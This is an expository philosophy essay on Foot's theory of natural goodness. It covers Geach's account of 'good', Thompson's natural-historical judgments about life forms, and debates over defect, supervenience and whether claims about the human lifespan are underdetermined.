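# Natural Goodness: Neo-Aristotelian Ethics and Facts About the Human Form of Life

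## What does it mean to call virtue a natural goodness?

Natural goodness is the idea in moral philosophy that a virtue such as justice or courage makes someone good as a human being in the way that deep roots make an oak good as an oak. Its defenders argue that both judgments rest on facts about how a kind of living thing lives. The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) gave the idea its name and its best-known statement in her book *Natural Goodness* (2001). She drew on Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach and Michael Thompson, and Rosalind Hursthouse developed a closely related view. Philosophers usually classify these views as neo-Aristotelian naturalism, because Aristotle too tied the human good to the kind of creature a human being is.

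In this literature, a *life form* is the kind of living thing an individual is, understood through how things of that kind live: what they eat, how they grow, how they raise their young. It is not a population or a gene pool. The *human form* is the life form that human beings share. To *flourish* is to live well as the kind of thing one is, so an owl, unlike a human being, needs to see in the dark to flourish. A *virtue* is a settled disposition to want and choose well in some part of life, which takes more than good intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that, on Foot's account, someone who means well but never bothers to learn basic first aid falls short in charity, because a charitable person would have cared enough to learn it.

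### Shallow roots and broken promises

Defenders of natural goodness think that the same pattern of judgment applies to an oak with shallow roots and to a man who breaks his promises whenever keeping them is inconvenient.

| | The oak | The promise-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the kind | Oaks have deep, sturdy roots. | Human beings live together by giving and keeping their word. |
| Fact about the individual | This oak has shallow roots. | This man breaks his word whenever it suits him. |
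| Verdict | This oak is defective in its roots. | This man is defective in his will. |

An individual that matches its kind is judged good. In *The Representation of Life* (1995), Thompson gives a rule for inferring defect: from "The S is F" and "This S is not F", infer "This S is defective in that it is not F". He calls the first premise a natural-historical judgment, the sort of remark heard in nature documentaries ("the wolf hunts in packs"), and exceptions do not refute it. He compares this rule with one for oddness, by which we infer from "Most A's are F" and "This A is not F" that this A is odd. If someone asks what the habits of most A's have to do with this one, the answer has to be "Not much, really", but Thompson's answer to the same question about the life form is "Everything", because anyone who describes a thing as alive is already thinking of it as a member of a kind.

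Foot adds that the fact about the kind must concern something that plays a part in the creature's life. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, a conversation with Voorhoeve (2009), she compared a peacock with the blue tits in her garden. The male peacock needs the colour in his tail to get a mate. The blue tit's little patch of blue has, as far as she knew, no such role, so a bird without it would be rare but not defective. Roots plainly play a part in a plant's life. For promises, Foot borrows Anscombe's point that human life depends on people getting one another to do things without physical force, and promising is one way they do this. The passage, from *Natural Goodness*, is reproduced in *Furthering Philippa Foot*, a thread on an online philosophy forum. Anscombe calls this sort of need an "Aristotelian necessity", something necessary "because and in so far as good hangs on it".

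Neo-Aristotelians accept that a defective oak and a man who breaks his word differ in obvious ways. The oak has had bad luck, but other people can call the man to account because a defect of will is his own. Thompson grants that the link between a stupid action and the human form is "far more complex and mediated" than the link between a sickly geranium and its kind. He and Foot claim that the judgments about the oak and the man still share a structure. The judgment about the man then depends on the statement that human beings live by keeping their word. A critic will ask why keeping promises belongs to human life any more than breaking them does, since people have long done both.

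### How "good" gets its standard

The pattern depends on a point about the word "good", and the classic argument for it is in the philosopher Peter Geach's article *Good and Evil* (1956). Geach distinguishes two sorts of adjective. "Red" is predicative, so "this is a red car" splits into "this is a car" and "this is red". One person could see from a distance that the thing is red, while a keener-sighted but colour-blind friend could see that it is a car. "Big" is attributive and doesn't split this way. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since a flea is an animal.

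Geach argues that "good" works like "big". We have to know what sort of thing something is to know what would make it good, so we could not discover that something is a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car. He concludes that things are never simply good or bad, only good or bad as things of a particular kind.

Geach argues that "good" keeps one meaning even though the standard for being good changes with the noun. He compares it to "the square of". No single number can multiply every number to give its square (2 must be multiplied by 2, 3 by 3), yet the phrase is unambiguous, and once somebody names the number, the square is fixed. In the same way, the noun fixes what a good one is, whatever the speaker happens to like. Geach meant this as an attack on the Oxford philosophers of his day who thought that "good" was mainly a word for commending things.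 He points out that a person can call someone a good burglar without commending him. He also rejected the view that goodness is a mysterious "non-natural" attribute. Nieswandt (2018), in *Peter Geach's Ethics*, stresses how much he draws from one uncontroversial piece of grammar.

Geach may go too far in denying that "bad" can be used without taking its standard from a noun. Someone can think a thumbscrew is a bad thing to have in the world while admitting that it is an excellent thumbscrew, and that looks like such a use. But Foot's view can hold even if Geach is wrong about this, because it requires only that one use of "good" takes its standard from the noun and describes its object.

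The more serious difficulty is deciding which nouns supply a standard. "Hygrometer" does, because anyone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't fully understand the word, but "event" does not. In Geach's example, Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event. Whether "human being" supplies a standard is less clear, because people are not instruments for some further job. Geach admits that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder than the others and says he thinks philosophers could manage it, but he goes no further. Foot and Thompson try to take the step by comparing human beings with plants and animals. They say that "human being" supplies a standard as "oak" and "owl" do, although oaks and owls are not tools either.

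### Good as an oak, useful to a carpenter

An oak's natural goodness depends only on the standards for oaks, though a tree that did badly by those standards may still yield timber that suits a carpenter. Foot told Lewis, in *Philippa Foot* (2003), an interview for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, that a river can be defective from our point of view, for example for irrigation, but never in its own right, since rivers have no species whose life they could fail to live. An owl that cannot see in the dark is defective whether or not anybody wants owls. Foot similarly told Voorhoeve that a lack of fierceness might be useful in a zoo predator and might still be a defect. Even if God had created some animal in order to have plenty of pink fur along the banks of the Monongahela, Thompson says, that purpose would have no place in an account of what the animal's parts do for the animal.

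What makes a creature good as one of its kind differs from what is good for it. In Foot's example, the swiftest deer outruns the herd and so is the one that falls into the hunter's trap. Its speed made it a good deer but did not benefit it that day. Some readers have taken her to mean that excellence and benefit merely tend to go together. Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, thinks the connection is tighter. Being in the trap is bad for the deer because it stops the deer from living as deer live, so even the idea of harm depends on the life form. Lott applies the same reasoning to bull elk, which fight over females every autumn and are often hurt. He says the wound is bad for the elk, but the fighting belongs to the good of an elk. These claims are consistent. A life form's good may involve danger, so "flourishing" should not be taken to mean comfort or safety.

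### From Anscombe to Foot

Foot traced her interest in moral philosophy to 1945, when news of the concentration camps reached Oxford. According to the prevailing theories, a moral judgment expresses an attitude. She told Voorhoeve that if such a theory were true, saying to a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong" would have no substance. She was sure the theories were mistaken long before she had an alternative.

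Foot drew first on Anscombe, her colleague at Somerville College. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) argued that there is nothing suspect in inferring what a plant needs from facts about the plant. She also suggested that the human species might "have" certain virtues in the way it has a certain number of teeth, which is not the average number found in actual people. She barely developed this suggestion. She thought moral philosophy should wait for a better philosophy of psychology, and she saw a "huge gap" where there should be an account of human nature, action, virtue and, above all, flourishing. She wrote that it was "a bit much to swallow" that a man in pain, hungry, poor and friendless is flourishing.

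Thompson, who had been Foot's graduate student in Los Angeles, turned the remark about teeth into a general account of how people think about living things in "The Representation of Life" (1995). Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) built the approach into a full-scale ethics of virtue, while insisting that human beings are part of the biological order. Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) then made the claim that vice is a natural defect, a fault in practical reason, which is the capacity to act on a view of what there is reason to do. (The book also reversed what she had earlier written about whether everybody has reason to be moral.)

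### What is natural about it

In everyday speech, "natural" often means usual, or untouched by human intervention. The pattern of judgment does not imply that usury or contraception is wrong because it is "unnatural" in this sense, though Thompson notes that critics expect a naturalist to go on to prove such things. How common or old a practice is does not settle whether it is good.

Philosophers use "naturalism" in at least two other senses. One is about what exists. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism* (2022), takes the core of any ethical naturalism to be that moral truths are, in all important respects, like truths that everyone already accepts as natural. If shallow roots can make an oak defective without any non-natural property, dishonesty can make a person defective in the same way. The other sense is about method, and counts a moral property as natural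 only if the sciences can study it. Jay Odenbaugh, among others, argues that Foot fails this second standard because her allies deny that science can supply all the relevant facts about human nature. Moosavi replies that naturalism about what exists is enough. Lott, who is on Foot's side, is content to leave the question open because he thinks her view commits nobody to naturalism even in Moosavi's sense.

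Unlike other naturalists, Foot does not define goodness as something one could in principle measure, such as pleasure, reproductive fitness or the satisfaction people report with their lives. Someone who torments children for fun enjoys it and might well report being satisfied with his life, but Foot told Lewis that such a person has a vice, in any age and any culture. In *Natural Goodness*, she writes that inability to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but that the choice of childlessness or celibacy need not be a defective choice, "because human good is not the same as plant or animal good". On her view, a person who survived to a ripe old age and left descendants but had no happiness would have lived a wretched life.

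That reply distinguishes her view from cruder evolutionary ethics, but it makes the human case harder than the oak's. An oak's growth, survival and reproduction largely determine what its roots are for. If human flourishing includes more than that, something else has to settle what it includes, and it isn't obvious that anything does. So a reader can accept the account of oaks and owls and still ask whether there are any such facts about human beings. Thompson concedes this in an appendix he later added to his essay. He says there might be a kind of animal for which justice is part of reasoning well, but that it would be a further claim that human beings are that kind. Callicles, the character in Plato's *Gorgias* who thinks the strong should take what they can, could accept the idea of a life form and still disagree about what the human one is like.

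The other question is how anyone could know that Callicles is wrong. People learned about owls by watching them, but in *Apprehending Human Form* (2004) Thompson opposes what he calls "an exaggerated empiricism" about human beings' knowledge of their own form. He says in the appendix that the place of justice in human life comes to us "from inside, so to speak", rather than from a close study of how people live. If he is right, an observer could record everything human beings do and still not know what makes one of them good. Otherwise, it should be possible to say which observations would show Callicles that he is wrong.

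## What kind of fact is a fact about a life form?

To know whether any observation could settle the argument with Callicles, we need to know what sort of statement "human beings live by keeping their word" is. One liar does not refute it, and nobody could prove it by counting kept promises. In *The Representation of Life*, which he later revised as part one of *Life and Action* (2008), Thompson tries to explain how such a statement can still be factual. Nearly all his examples are plants and animals, and the account has to work for them before anyone can apply it to people.

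### The grammar of a nature documentary

Thompson asks us to imagine a film about bobcats. The narrator says that the female gives birth to two to four cubs in the spring, while the screen shows one mother with exactly three. If those cubs die of distemper, the director can film another family in the summer without deceiving anybody. The switch would be deceptive in a biography of the first family, but this narrator is talking about the bobcat, and the animals on the screen illustrate it.

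The canonical form of a natural-historical judgment is "The S is (or has, or does) F", where S is a kind of living thing and F is something we could also say of an individual. English has other ways to make the same judgment, such as "S's do F" or "It belongs to an S to do F". The wording alone doesn't settle whether a sentence expresses such a judgment. "The domestic cat has four legs" does, but someone who cries out that the domestic cat has three legs is talking about a particular cat. Thompson makes the same point with a field guide, where an entry such as "Four legs. Black fur. Nocturnal" describes a kind of animal in the same grammar that a wanted poster uses to describe one man.

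These judgments use a present tense that has little to do with the present moment. In the middle of winter we can say that the bobcat gives birth in spring. The order of events within a life matters ("in infancy", "in the seventh year"), but whether they happen last year or next year does not. Thompson thinks that nobody could understand what it is for a raindrop to fall without understanding what it is for the falling to be over, whereas somebody could understand that a certain kind of bird is crested without any idea of its ceasing to be crested. We do speak of extinct kinds in the past tense, but he regards that as a later addition to the language. In a note to *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson calls the judgments only relatively atemporal. He also finds it odd that a past event can illustrate a present generalization, as in "S's characteristically do F; this one did it yesterday."

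### Neither all nor most

Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, borrow an example from the biologists Oberhauser and Solensky, who write that all monarch butterflies go through five larval stages. On the same page, the biologists report studies in which over 90% of monarchs died as eggs or larvae. The first statement describes how a monarch develops. It is true even though very few monarchs complete the five stages, so it cannot mean that all or most of them do.

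Natural-historical judgments also combine in a way that statistics do not. If 60% of a species have feature F and 60% have feature G, as few as 20% may have both, so "most have both" doesn't follow from "most have F" and "most have G". But if the bobcat breeds in spring and the bobcat nurses its young for several weeks, then the bobcat does both. Thompson notes that by repeating this step we could build a long description of the bobcat that no bobcat has ever fully met. He accepts that many of the features in a natural history must belong to many individuals, and denies only that we can infer from the truth of any one judgment how many individuals it fits.

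Thompson denies that natural-historical judgments are ordinary generalizations with an unspoken "if nothing interferes", because we can't tell what counts as interference until we know how the creature lives. A bobcat cub dies if its mother leaves it alone and grows if she nurses it. We count her nursing as part of the cub's natural course, rather than as interference with its withering, because bobcat mothers nurse their young, and that is itself a natural-historical judgment. A caterpillar gets no such care, so it is on its natural course when it is alone.

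Adding "in normal conditions" works no better. "Water is a liquid" rests on unspoken conditions, such as room temperature, but these are normal for us and not for water, which is just as much water when it is ice or steam. Suppose that bobcats breed only if a certain hormone flows in late winter and only at a certain altitude. Someone who spells out these conditions is telling us more about bobcats.

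The German logician Gottlob Frege suggested another reading, on which "the horse is a four-legged animal" means that all *properly constituted* horses have four legs. On that reading, natural-historical judgments would be evaluations from the start, and deriving evaluations from them would be no achievement. Thompson answers that if a properly constituted horse is one that is as a horse should be in every respect, there probably isn't one, and then any claim about all of them would be trivially true. Saying that every horse *ought* to have four legs doesn't help either. We would have to specify the sense of "ought", since somebody might also say that every cockroach ought to be killed. The obvious way to specify it is "ought, considering just that it is a horse", but that brings back the kind of thing we were trying to do without. So Thompson takes the factual judgment as basic and explains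 the evaluation through it.

Natural-historical judgments are also connected by "in order that". A plant has blossoms of a certain shape in order that insects should come and spread its pollen. Thompson distinguishes this connection from intention. A man who steps behind a pillar to avoid a professor may fail because she sees him anyway. But if the frog's heart beats in order that the blood should circulate, it follows that the heart beats and the blood circulates. (One sick frog's heart may fail to move its blood, but the judgment is about the frog as a life form.) The explanation is also the same for each frog's heart that a student sees contracting on a dissecting table, whereas two men behind pillars may have different reasons for being there.

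Descriptions of techniques work in much the same way. If the point of a lye bath is to harden the leather, then tanners use the bath and the leather hardens. But unlike a technique, a life form can exist without anyone having thought of it, and many exist that nobody has noticed. So if a natural history describes anything at all, it describes something that existed before anyone described it.

### Recognising something as alive

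So far this shows only that people talk about plants and animals in an unusual way, and a critic could regard this as a quaint habit that science has outgrown. Thompson argues that we could not do without this way of talking. Biology textbooks typically list "signs of life", such as growth, response to stimuli and reproduction. But a trash heap also grows, and to exclude it we have to say that we mean the kind of growth living things do, which relies on the idea of life that the list was supposed to explain. Thompson thinks every item on the list has this problem.

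Lockhart and Lott set out the positive argument in three steps:

1. To recognise something as alive, we must recognise it as undergoing some vital process, such as digesting, hunting or reproducing.
2. To recognise something as a vital process, we must see it as part of how a certain kind of creature lives.
3. So to recognise something as alive, we must think of it as having a life form.

The opening premise is hard to dispute. "Vital process" means "biological process," and to be alive is to undergo such processes. If we could not recognize growth, feeding, or any other such process in a thing, we would have no reason to think it was an organism.

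The argument depends mostly on its premise about kinds of creature. Lockhart and Lott support this premise by pointing out that physical events and vital processes do not match one to one. Feeding can involve very different chemistry in different creatures, and the same chemistry can amount to different processes. In mitosis, a cell copies its chromosomes, sorts them and splits in two. This is reproduction in an amoeba, because it produces a second amoeba, but it is part of self-maintenance in a horse, because there is still only one horse. Thompson, who uses a human being where Lockhart and Lott use a horse, says that no closer study of the cells would reveal the difference.

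He also imagines a kind of shark that lives on plankton, which it filters from the water through its sides. It still chases small fish and takes them in, which looks like eating but isn't. Nothing from the fish reaches its blood, and they turn into a foul brew that it spits at predators.

These examples don't quite establish the premise. Someone who looks up from the microscope will see a horse, and that one animal seems to be all the context we need to tell self-maintenance from reproduction. Similarly, a biologist could follow the fish through this one shark and find that the fish never becomes food. The examples show only that what a part is doing depends on the whole creature, not that it depends on the creature's kind.

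Processes that never finish provide better support. Thompson takes from Anscombe the point that an acorn is a seed whether or not it ever produces an oak. If a squirrel eats the acorn, no oak grows from it, but the squirrel still ate a seed. A chemist could tell us what will happen to the acorn in wet soil, dry soil or a vat of acid, but in chemistry the question "What happens next?" makes no sense unless the circumstances are specified. In biology it has an answer without them. After a monarch's second larval stage comes the third, even for a larva that a bird is about to eat. That answer can't come from the larva's own future, because the larva won't reach the third stage.

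Thompson uses "life form" to mean whatever statements such as "the oak comes from an acorn" are about, so he isn't adding an invisible object to the acorn. A critic may still say that the acorn's physical make-up and the history that produced it account for everything here without a life form. But the critic would then have to say which of the many things the acorn could turn into, depending on its circumstances, makes it a seed, and that is difficult to do without saying how oaks live.

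The conclusion is about how we must think, and it doesn't tell us anything specific about oaks. Lockhart and Lott compare it to Kant's claim that we need the concept of substance to have experience at all, but must learn from experience which substances there are. Likewise, biologists learn about monarchs by watching them, though Thompson makes an exception for our knowledge of our own life form. Tim Lewens, a philosopher of biology, grants the argument but asks what could make one judgment about a life form true and a rival judgment false.

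If the argument is right, laboratory scientists make natural-historical judgments too. Lockhart and Lott picked an article more or less at random from the journal *Cell*. In it, Li and colleagues describe, though in technical language, what the protein skeleton under the membrane of a pig's red blood cells is like and what it does. If a disease deformed this skeleton in 99% of domestic pigs, they would have no reason to retract the article.

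### From a life form to a defect

Thompson's rule lets us infer a defect from a natural-historical judgment and a fact about an individual. The nine-banded armadillo has four legs and this one has three, so this one is missing a leg. A snake has no legs, but it isn't missing any. Similarly, a person who can't see a tomato change color as it ripens has something wrong with their eyes, but a house cat that can't see it doesn't. Thompson calls the rule "simple-minded", and he thinks "natural defect" is a rather artificial category, because we normally use more specific words like "lame" or "blind". He says that what merely ought to be so in the individual really *is* so in its form. When we call the armadillo defective, we compare a fact about it with a fact about its form, and neither fact is about what anybody wants.

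But the rule is too generous as it stands, because it would condemn a drab-headed blue tit, the bird that Foot thought merely rare. As Levy (2009) explains, she complained that Thompson had not properly isolated the judgments that support evaluations. Her remedy amounts to an extra premise, the second one here:

- The S has F.
- F plays a part in the life cycle of the S.
- This S lacks F.
- So this S is defective in lacking F.

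Foot says that a feature of a plant or non-human animal plays a part in the life cycle of its species if it contributes, directly or indirectly, to self-maintenance or reproduction. Roots bring in nourishment, for example, and birds rear their young in nests. To find out whether a feature plays such a part, we ask what good it does.

It isn't obvious whether this corrects Thompson or only clarifies him. One could say that the blue patch belongs to the natural history of the blue tit but does not bear on goodness. Lockhart and Lott suspect that it is better to leave the patch out of the natural history, because a natural history describes how a creature lives and the patch plays no part in that. Thompson's rule could then stay as he wrote it. But he introduced natural-historical judgments through field guides, and much of what they contain, such as the colour of a bird's cap, would no longer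 count unless it played a part in how the bird lives.

On either reading, we can't tell whether a feature's absence is a defect until we know what the feature does. We can be wrong about that, so a discovery about animal behaviour could overturn a judgment of natural goodness. If the blue patch turned out to help blue tits choose their mates, the drab bird would be defective after all. In *Natural Goodness*, Foot makes the converse point about the honey bee's dance. If other bees did not find nectar by reacting to it, and it did the dancer no good either, there would be nothing wrong with a bee that didn't dance.

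Foot uses "function" to mean a *life-cycle function*, the part a feature plays in the life of present members of the kind. She warns against confusing it with what philosophers of biology call a *selected-effects function*, the effect for which past selection favoured the feature. Lockhart and Lott illustrate the difference with William Harvey, who wrote that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood through the arteries. He was describing what hearts do in an animal's life, and he could have been right whether God made hearts or they arose by natural processes. Lockhart and Lott think that many working biologists use "function" as Foot does. Millum (2006) disagrees. He argues that an evolutionary notion taken from the philosopher Ruth Millikan explains our talk of functions better, and that we should follow it where the two notions conflict.

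Survival and reproduction can't give us a measure of goodness that we could apply to a creature without knowing its life form. For example, we can't say that a cell dividing by mitosis is reproducing until we know whether it is an amoeba or part of a horse.

### Identical plants, different verdicts

If an individual's goodness depends on its life form, then one individual could be defective while another exactly like it was not. Thompson comes close to saying this in a footnote about two plant species that evolved separately, one in the Arctic and one in Brazil. One is compact and creeping and the other is tall and upright, but only because they grow in different soils and climates. By a fluke, their seeds are physically identical. He says that the seeds still require different descriptions.

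Suppose the Arctic plant is the creeping one, and that creeping keeps it out of the wind. A bird then carries an Arctic seed to Brazil, where it grows up tall beside a native plant. The two are physically alike and grow in the same soil among the same insects. But plants of the Arctic kind creep, so the one from the Arctic seed has a natural defect and its neighbour doesn't.

Goodness *supervenes* on natural facts if there can be no difference in goodness without some difference in the natural facts. The two plants differ in one natural respect, their ancestry, so a defender of natural goodness can still hold that goodness supervenes on the natural facts as a whole. But she must give up *local* supervenience, the claim that two living things must be equally good if they are alike in themselves and in everything around them that affects them.

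Some naturalists find that hard to accept. Part of naturalism's appeal was that the goodness of a living thing would lie in the thing itself and its dealings with its surroundings, where anyone could look for it. The plant grown from the transplanted seed draws the same insects as its neighbour and sets just as much seed, so its ancestry makes no difference to how well it does. Foot wrote in *Natural Goodness* that there must be a systematic connection between natural goodness and benefit, but here the defective plant is doing as well as the sound one. She did accept a milder case, saying that a deer in a zoo that can't run well is defective even if its slowness does it no harm there. But a zoo is an unusual place for a deer, whereas Brazil might suit the plant and its descendants indefinitely.

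The same worry comes up about real organisms, which often adjust to unusual bodies. Suppose a goat is born without usable forelegs and learns to get about on its hind legs, and its bones and muscles change shape to suit. Goats walk on four legs, so the standard view counts each of these changes as one more departure from how goats live. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, argues that the standard view is wrong about individuals with uniquely adaptive adjustments, because it measures them against what is characteristic of the species. She offers an account of natural goodness that does not rely on natural history. Her objection seems right about the goat's adjustments, since it would be strange to call the reshaped bones a further defect when they keep the animal alive. But Foot's verdict that the lack of usable forelegs is itself a defect still looks correct.

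Denying local supervenience is less strange than it first sounds. The word "color" is spelled correctly in an American newspaper and incorrectly in a British one, even if the ink marks are identical, yet misspellings are real. Thompson uses a similar comparison in his notes to *Apprehending Human Form*, where he likens a life form to a language and a species to the community that speaks it. He also insists there that when we look beyond the individual, we look to the form and not to its other members. This is harder to understand, since the seed in Brazil has the Arctic form only because it came from Arctic plants, which are other members. Thompson could reply that descent settles which form a plant has, while the form settles what is good in it. But then the comparison with spelling helps less than it seemed to, because a spelling is correct in American English only because Americans write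 that way.

Thompson's most extreme example is a creature accidentally produced when lightning strikes a swamp, and identical to him part for part. He says that because it has no life form, it has no ears to hear with and no head to turn, and it isn't even alive. He suspects that the story may go beyond what philosophers can sensibly imagine, but he thinks that if we allow it, even twenty years of apparent breathing and eating would not give the creature a determinate form. Many readers will be surer that the creature would be alive by then than they are of any premise about vital processes, and they could take the example as a reason to reject the premise. A less drastic response is that the creature's own way of living could come to count as its form. But then some facts about how an individual actually lives would help to set its standard, which is close to what critics like Moosavi want.

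As a compromise, Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* allows that if some members of a species have adapted well to an environment that is hostile to the rest, this can be a reason to treat them as a subspecies and, with hindsight, to withdraw the judgment that they were defective. The descendants of the seed in Brazil could then be good plants of a new kind. But someone would still have to say when a departure from the old way of living had become a new one, and Thompson doesn't expect it always to be clear whether two life forms are the same or different, any more than it is with languages. The compromise also wouldn't help the goat, since no other goats live as it does.

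## What makes a claim about a life form true?

Under Hursthouse's compromise, somebody still has to decide which description of the plants in Brazil is correct. Tim Lewens thinks that neo-Aristotelians face this difficulty with every life form, including those that aren't changing. In *Species natures* (2020), he argues that natural-historical judgments are *underdetermined*, meaning that all the evidence fits several incompatible descriptions.

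Foot and Thompson deny that a natural-historical judgment reports what most members of a kind do, so we can't settle it by counting. They also deny that it reports what natural selection favoured in the past, so evolutionary history can't settle it either. Lewens therefore finds it "unclear what makes it the case" that one such judgment is true and a competing one false. His objection would apply to judgments about zebras and jellyfish as much as to those about human beings.

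### Sixty or a hundred and ten

One of Lewens's examples is about people, though only about how long they live. It contrasts "the human lives until 110" with "the human lives until 60". Most people die before 110, but most monarch butterflies die as eggs or larvae, and that doesn't refute the statement that the monarch goes through five larval stages. So someone who favours 110 can say that people who die at 85 have had their lives cut short, like a larva eaten by a bird. Someone who favours 60 can say that the same people have outlived the human life cycle, as a pet may far outlive its wild relatives. Both views are consistent with all the records of when people die.

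Whether someone has a natural defect can depend on which claim about the human lifespan is true. Thompson's rule implies that a woman who wears out and dies at 85 was defective if the human lives until 110, but not if the human lives until 60.

We can't use the average age at death to decide between them, because it rises when a city cleans up its water supply, and nobody thinks that cleaner water changes the human form. An evolutionary account of ageing might explain why human bodies wear out when they do, but Foot's notion of function doesn't rely on evolutionary history.

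### A rabbit among monkeys

Lewens has a further argument, which makes one possible neo-Aristotelian reply look risky. A neo-Aristotelian might say that we can often just see how a creature lives, and that no one outside philosophy wonders whether rabbits hop. Lewens's argument draws on psychological work on *folk essentialism*, the intuitive belief that certain categories, such as "tiger" or "gold", have an underlying reality beyond what we can see. The psychologist Susan Gelman has studied this belief in children for over 40 years, and *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) reviews the main experiments.

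In a 1991 study, Gelman and Wellman told children about a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit. They asked whether it would rather have carrots or a banana, and whether it would be good at hopping or climbing. By the age of four or five, children tend to answer that it would prefer carrots and be good at hopping. They also tend to think that a dog without its insides could no longer bark, and that a porcupine made to look like a cactus is still a porcupine. According to Gelman, researchers have consistently found such beliefs about animals around the world, although children's experience of animals varies widely.

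*Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* describes a version of the experiment in which Sousa and colleagues told children and adults about a cow's baby adopted by a pig. Every age group tended to say that the baby would grow up to be a cow. Later in the story, the baby fell ill, and a doctor replaced all the blood it had from its cow mother with blood from the pig. The adults still expected a cow, but the children now tended to expect a pig. The children seem to have been sure that something inside the animal determined its kind, without being sure what it was. Gelman calls the essence a "placeholder" for this reason.

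If people are disposed from early childhood to think of animals as having natures, they will find judgments about life forms convincing whether or not life forms exist. Gelman calls essentialism a cognitive bias and points out that it misleads people even about biological species, whose members don't all share the same inner property. Lewens had already argued in *Human nature* (2012) that our folk psychology tempts us to accept a misleading Aristotelian picture of species.

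People are also quick to accept general statements about animals. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier finding about invented animals called morseths. People who hear that "Morseths have silver fur" assume that nearly all morseths do, yet they accept the statement as true when only 10% of morseths have silver fur. Someone could easily see a few animals and become confident about how the whole kind lives.

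The essence that children believe in is an ingredient inside the animal that makes it what it is, but a life form in Thompson's sense is not such an ingredient. He says that his Arctic and Brazilian seeds have different life forms even though they are physically identical inside. So evidence that species have no inner essence doesn't count against him.

There is also evidence that children can think in the way Thompson describes. In *Do Lions Have Manes?* (2012), Brandone, Cimpian and colleagues asked 36 five-year-olds pairs of questions about properties that are equally common in a kind, such as whether lions have manes and whether lions are boys. Only male lions have manes, so a child judging by numbers should give both questions the same answer. The children instead took the questions to be about lions as a kind. *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*,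 a study of how children think about an invented group of people, found that they can think in terms of kinds without believing in essences. If the same is true of animals, a person could make natural-historical judgments without being a folk essentialist.

Besides, the children were right about the rabbit. We may have a disposition to believe something because it usually leads to true beliefs. Still, the experiments give us a reason not to rely on a judgment about a life form just because it seems obvious, so neo-Aristotelians need to say which observations support such judgments.

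### Zebra kidneys and otter fur

Lockhart and Lott reply to Lewens by dividing his objection into four questions. They ask what could make a natural-historical judgment true and how anyone could know this. They ask both questions about life forms in general and then about hard cases such as the human lifespan.

| | Judgments about life forms in general | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it true? | The parts and processes it describes exist and play the role it gives them. | The truth may cover a range, or there may be no precise answer. |
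| How could we know? | We observe individuals and revise our idea of how their kind lives. | We look for more evidence about the role a feature plays. |

Lockhart and Lott use the zebra's kidneys as an easy case. "The zebra's kidneys help balance the amount of fluid in its body" is true if there are zebras, they have kidneys, and balancing fluid is a role that the kidneys play. "The zebra's kidneys store the zebra's sperm" is false because no such process takes place. A critic may object that "a role that the kidneys play" is what needed explaining. Lockhart and Lott answer that the critic has given no reason to think a fact about an organism must be either a statistic or a fact about its evolution. Without such a reason, the critic is only repeating what Foot and Thompson already say about natural-historical judgments.

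This seems right about kidneys. A vet who found that a zebra's kidneys had failed would expect problems with its fluids, not with its sperm production. It's hard to see what further fact we would need in order to say which role the kidneys play.

The lifespan is harder, but Lockhart and Lott point out that we can only ask about lifespans of 60 and 110 because we already know a good deal about human life. "The human lives to be four" is plainly false, and it would still be false if some disaster killed everybody by that age, because a four-year-old isn't fully developed. They allow that some very precise questions about a life form may have no answer, and that others may have complicated answers because creatures of one kind can act differently in different circumstances or grow in either of two ways.

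Lockhart and Lott prefer to say that the true judgment about the human lifespan gives a range. They compare it to the sea otter, which has no blubber and depends on its fur to keep warm. According to the US Department of the Interior, the fur has between 600,000 and 1,000,000 hair follicles per square inch. An otter with 900,000 isn't defective, but one with 100,000 would be defective and presumably cold. So it's false, strictly speaking, that the sea otter has 1,000,000 follicles per square inch. Likewise, they say, it's false that the human lives to 60 and false that the human lives to 110, because the human doesn't live to any specific age.

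The otter example works because the standard comes from what the fur does, not from the range of follicle densities. An otter with 100,000 follicles has too few because it would freeze. The two figures in the range are presumably the lowest and highest densities that people have measured, which makes the range a statistic. An otter with 1,100,000 follicles would fall outside it, but nobody would call the otter defective for that.

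Nothing quite like this fixes the limits of a human lifespan. Growing up and raising children set a rough lower limit, since someone who dies at 15 has done neither, but it's much less clear what would set an upper limit. So we probably can't say whether the woman who died at 85 had a natural defect. Neo-Aristotelians can accept this, since few people wanted to know whether she had one, but they have to admit that the question "Is this a defect?" sometimes has no answer.

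### How to find out how a creature lives

Lewens focuses mostly on how we could know such things. Lott had written that birds of paradise attract mates with their long tails, and Lewens asks how anyone could establish that this is characteristic of them. Lockhart and Lott answer that we find out by watching the birds mate and seeing what the tails do.

They describe this kind of observation as back-and-forth interpretation. Suppose an ornithologist sees an unfamiliar bird swoop from a tree and scoop up a mouse. He judges that the bird is hunting and forms a first idea of how "this sort of animal" gets its food. That idea affects how he understands the next bird he sees, which may in turn lead him to change the idea.

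The sceptic's argument, as Lockhart and Lott reconstruct it, goes like this:

1. We only ever observe individuals.
2. Natural-historical judgments are general.
3. They aren't statistical generalizations that follow from facts about individuals, and evolutionary theory doesn't support them either.
4. So our observations never fully justify them.

Lockhart and Lott reject the opening premise. If Thompson is right that we can't recognise hunting without some idea of what kind of creature is doing it, then the ornithologist always observes an individual as a member of a kind, and so he can learn about the kind from it.

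This answer is a little hasty. The bird does belong to some kind, but it may be a starving fruit-eater that has never touched a mouse before. Lockhart and Lott agree that the ornithologist could be wrong and that he needs to see more birds. But then it matters how many of the birds hunt mice. That is fine, because the number that do can be evidence of how the bird lives, even though "the bird hunts mice" doesn't mean that most of them do, just as a fever is evidence of an infection without being one. Lewens is right that statistics don't settle what a natural-historical judgment means, but they can still help us decide whether to believe it.

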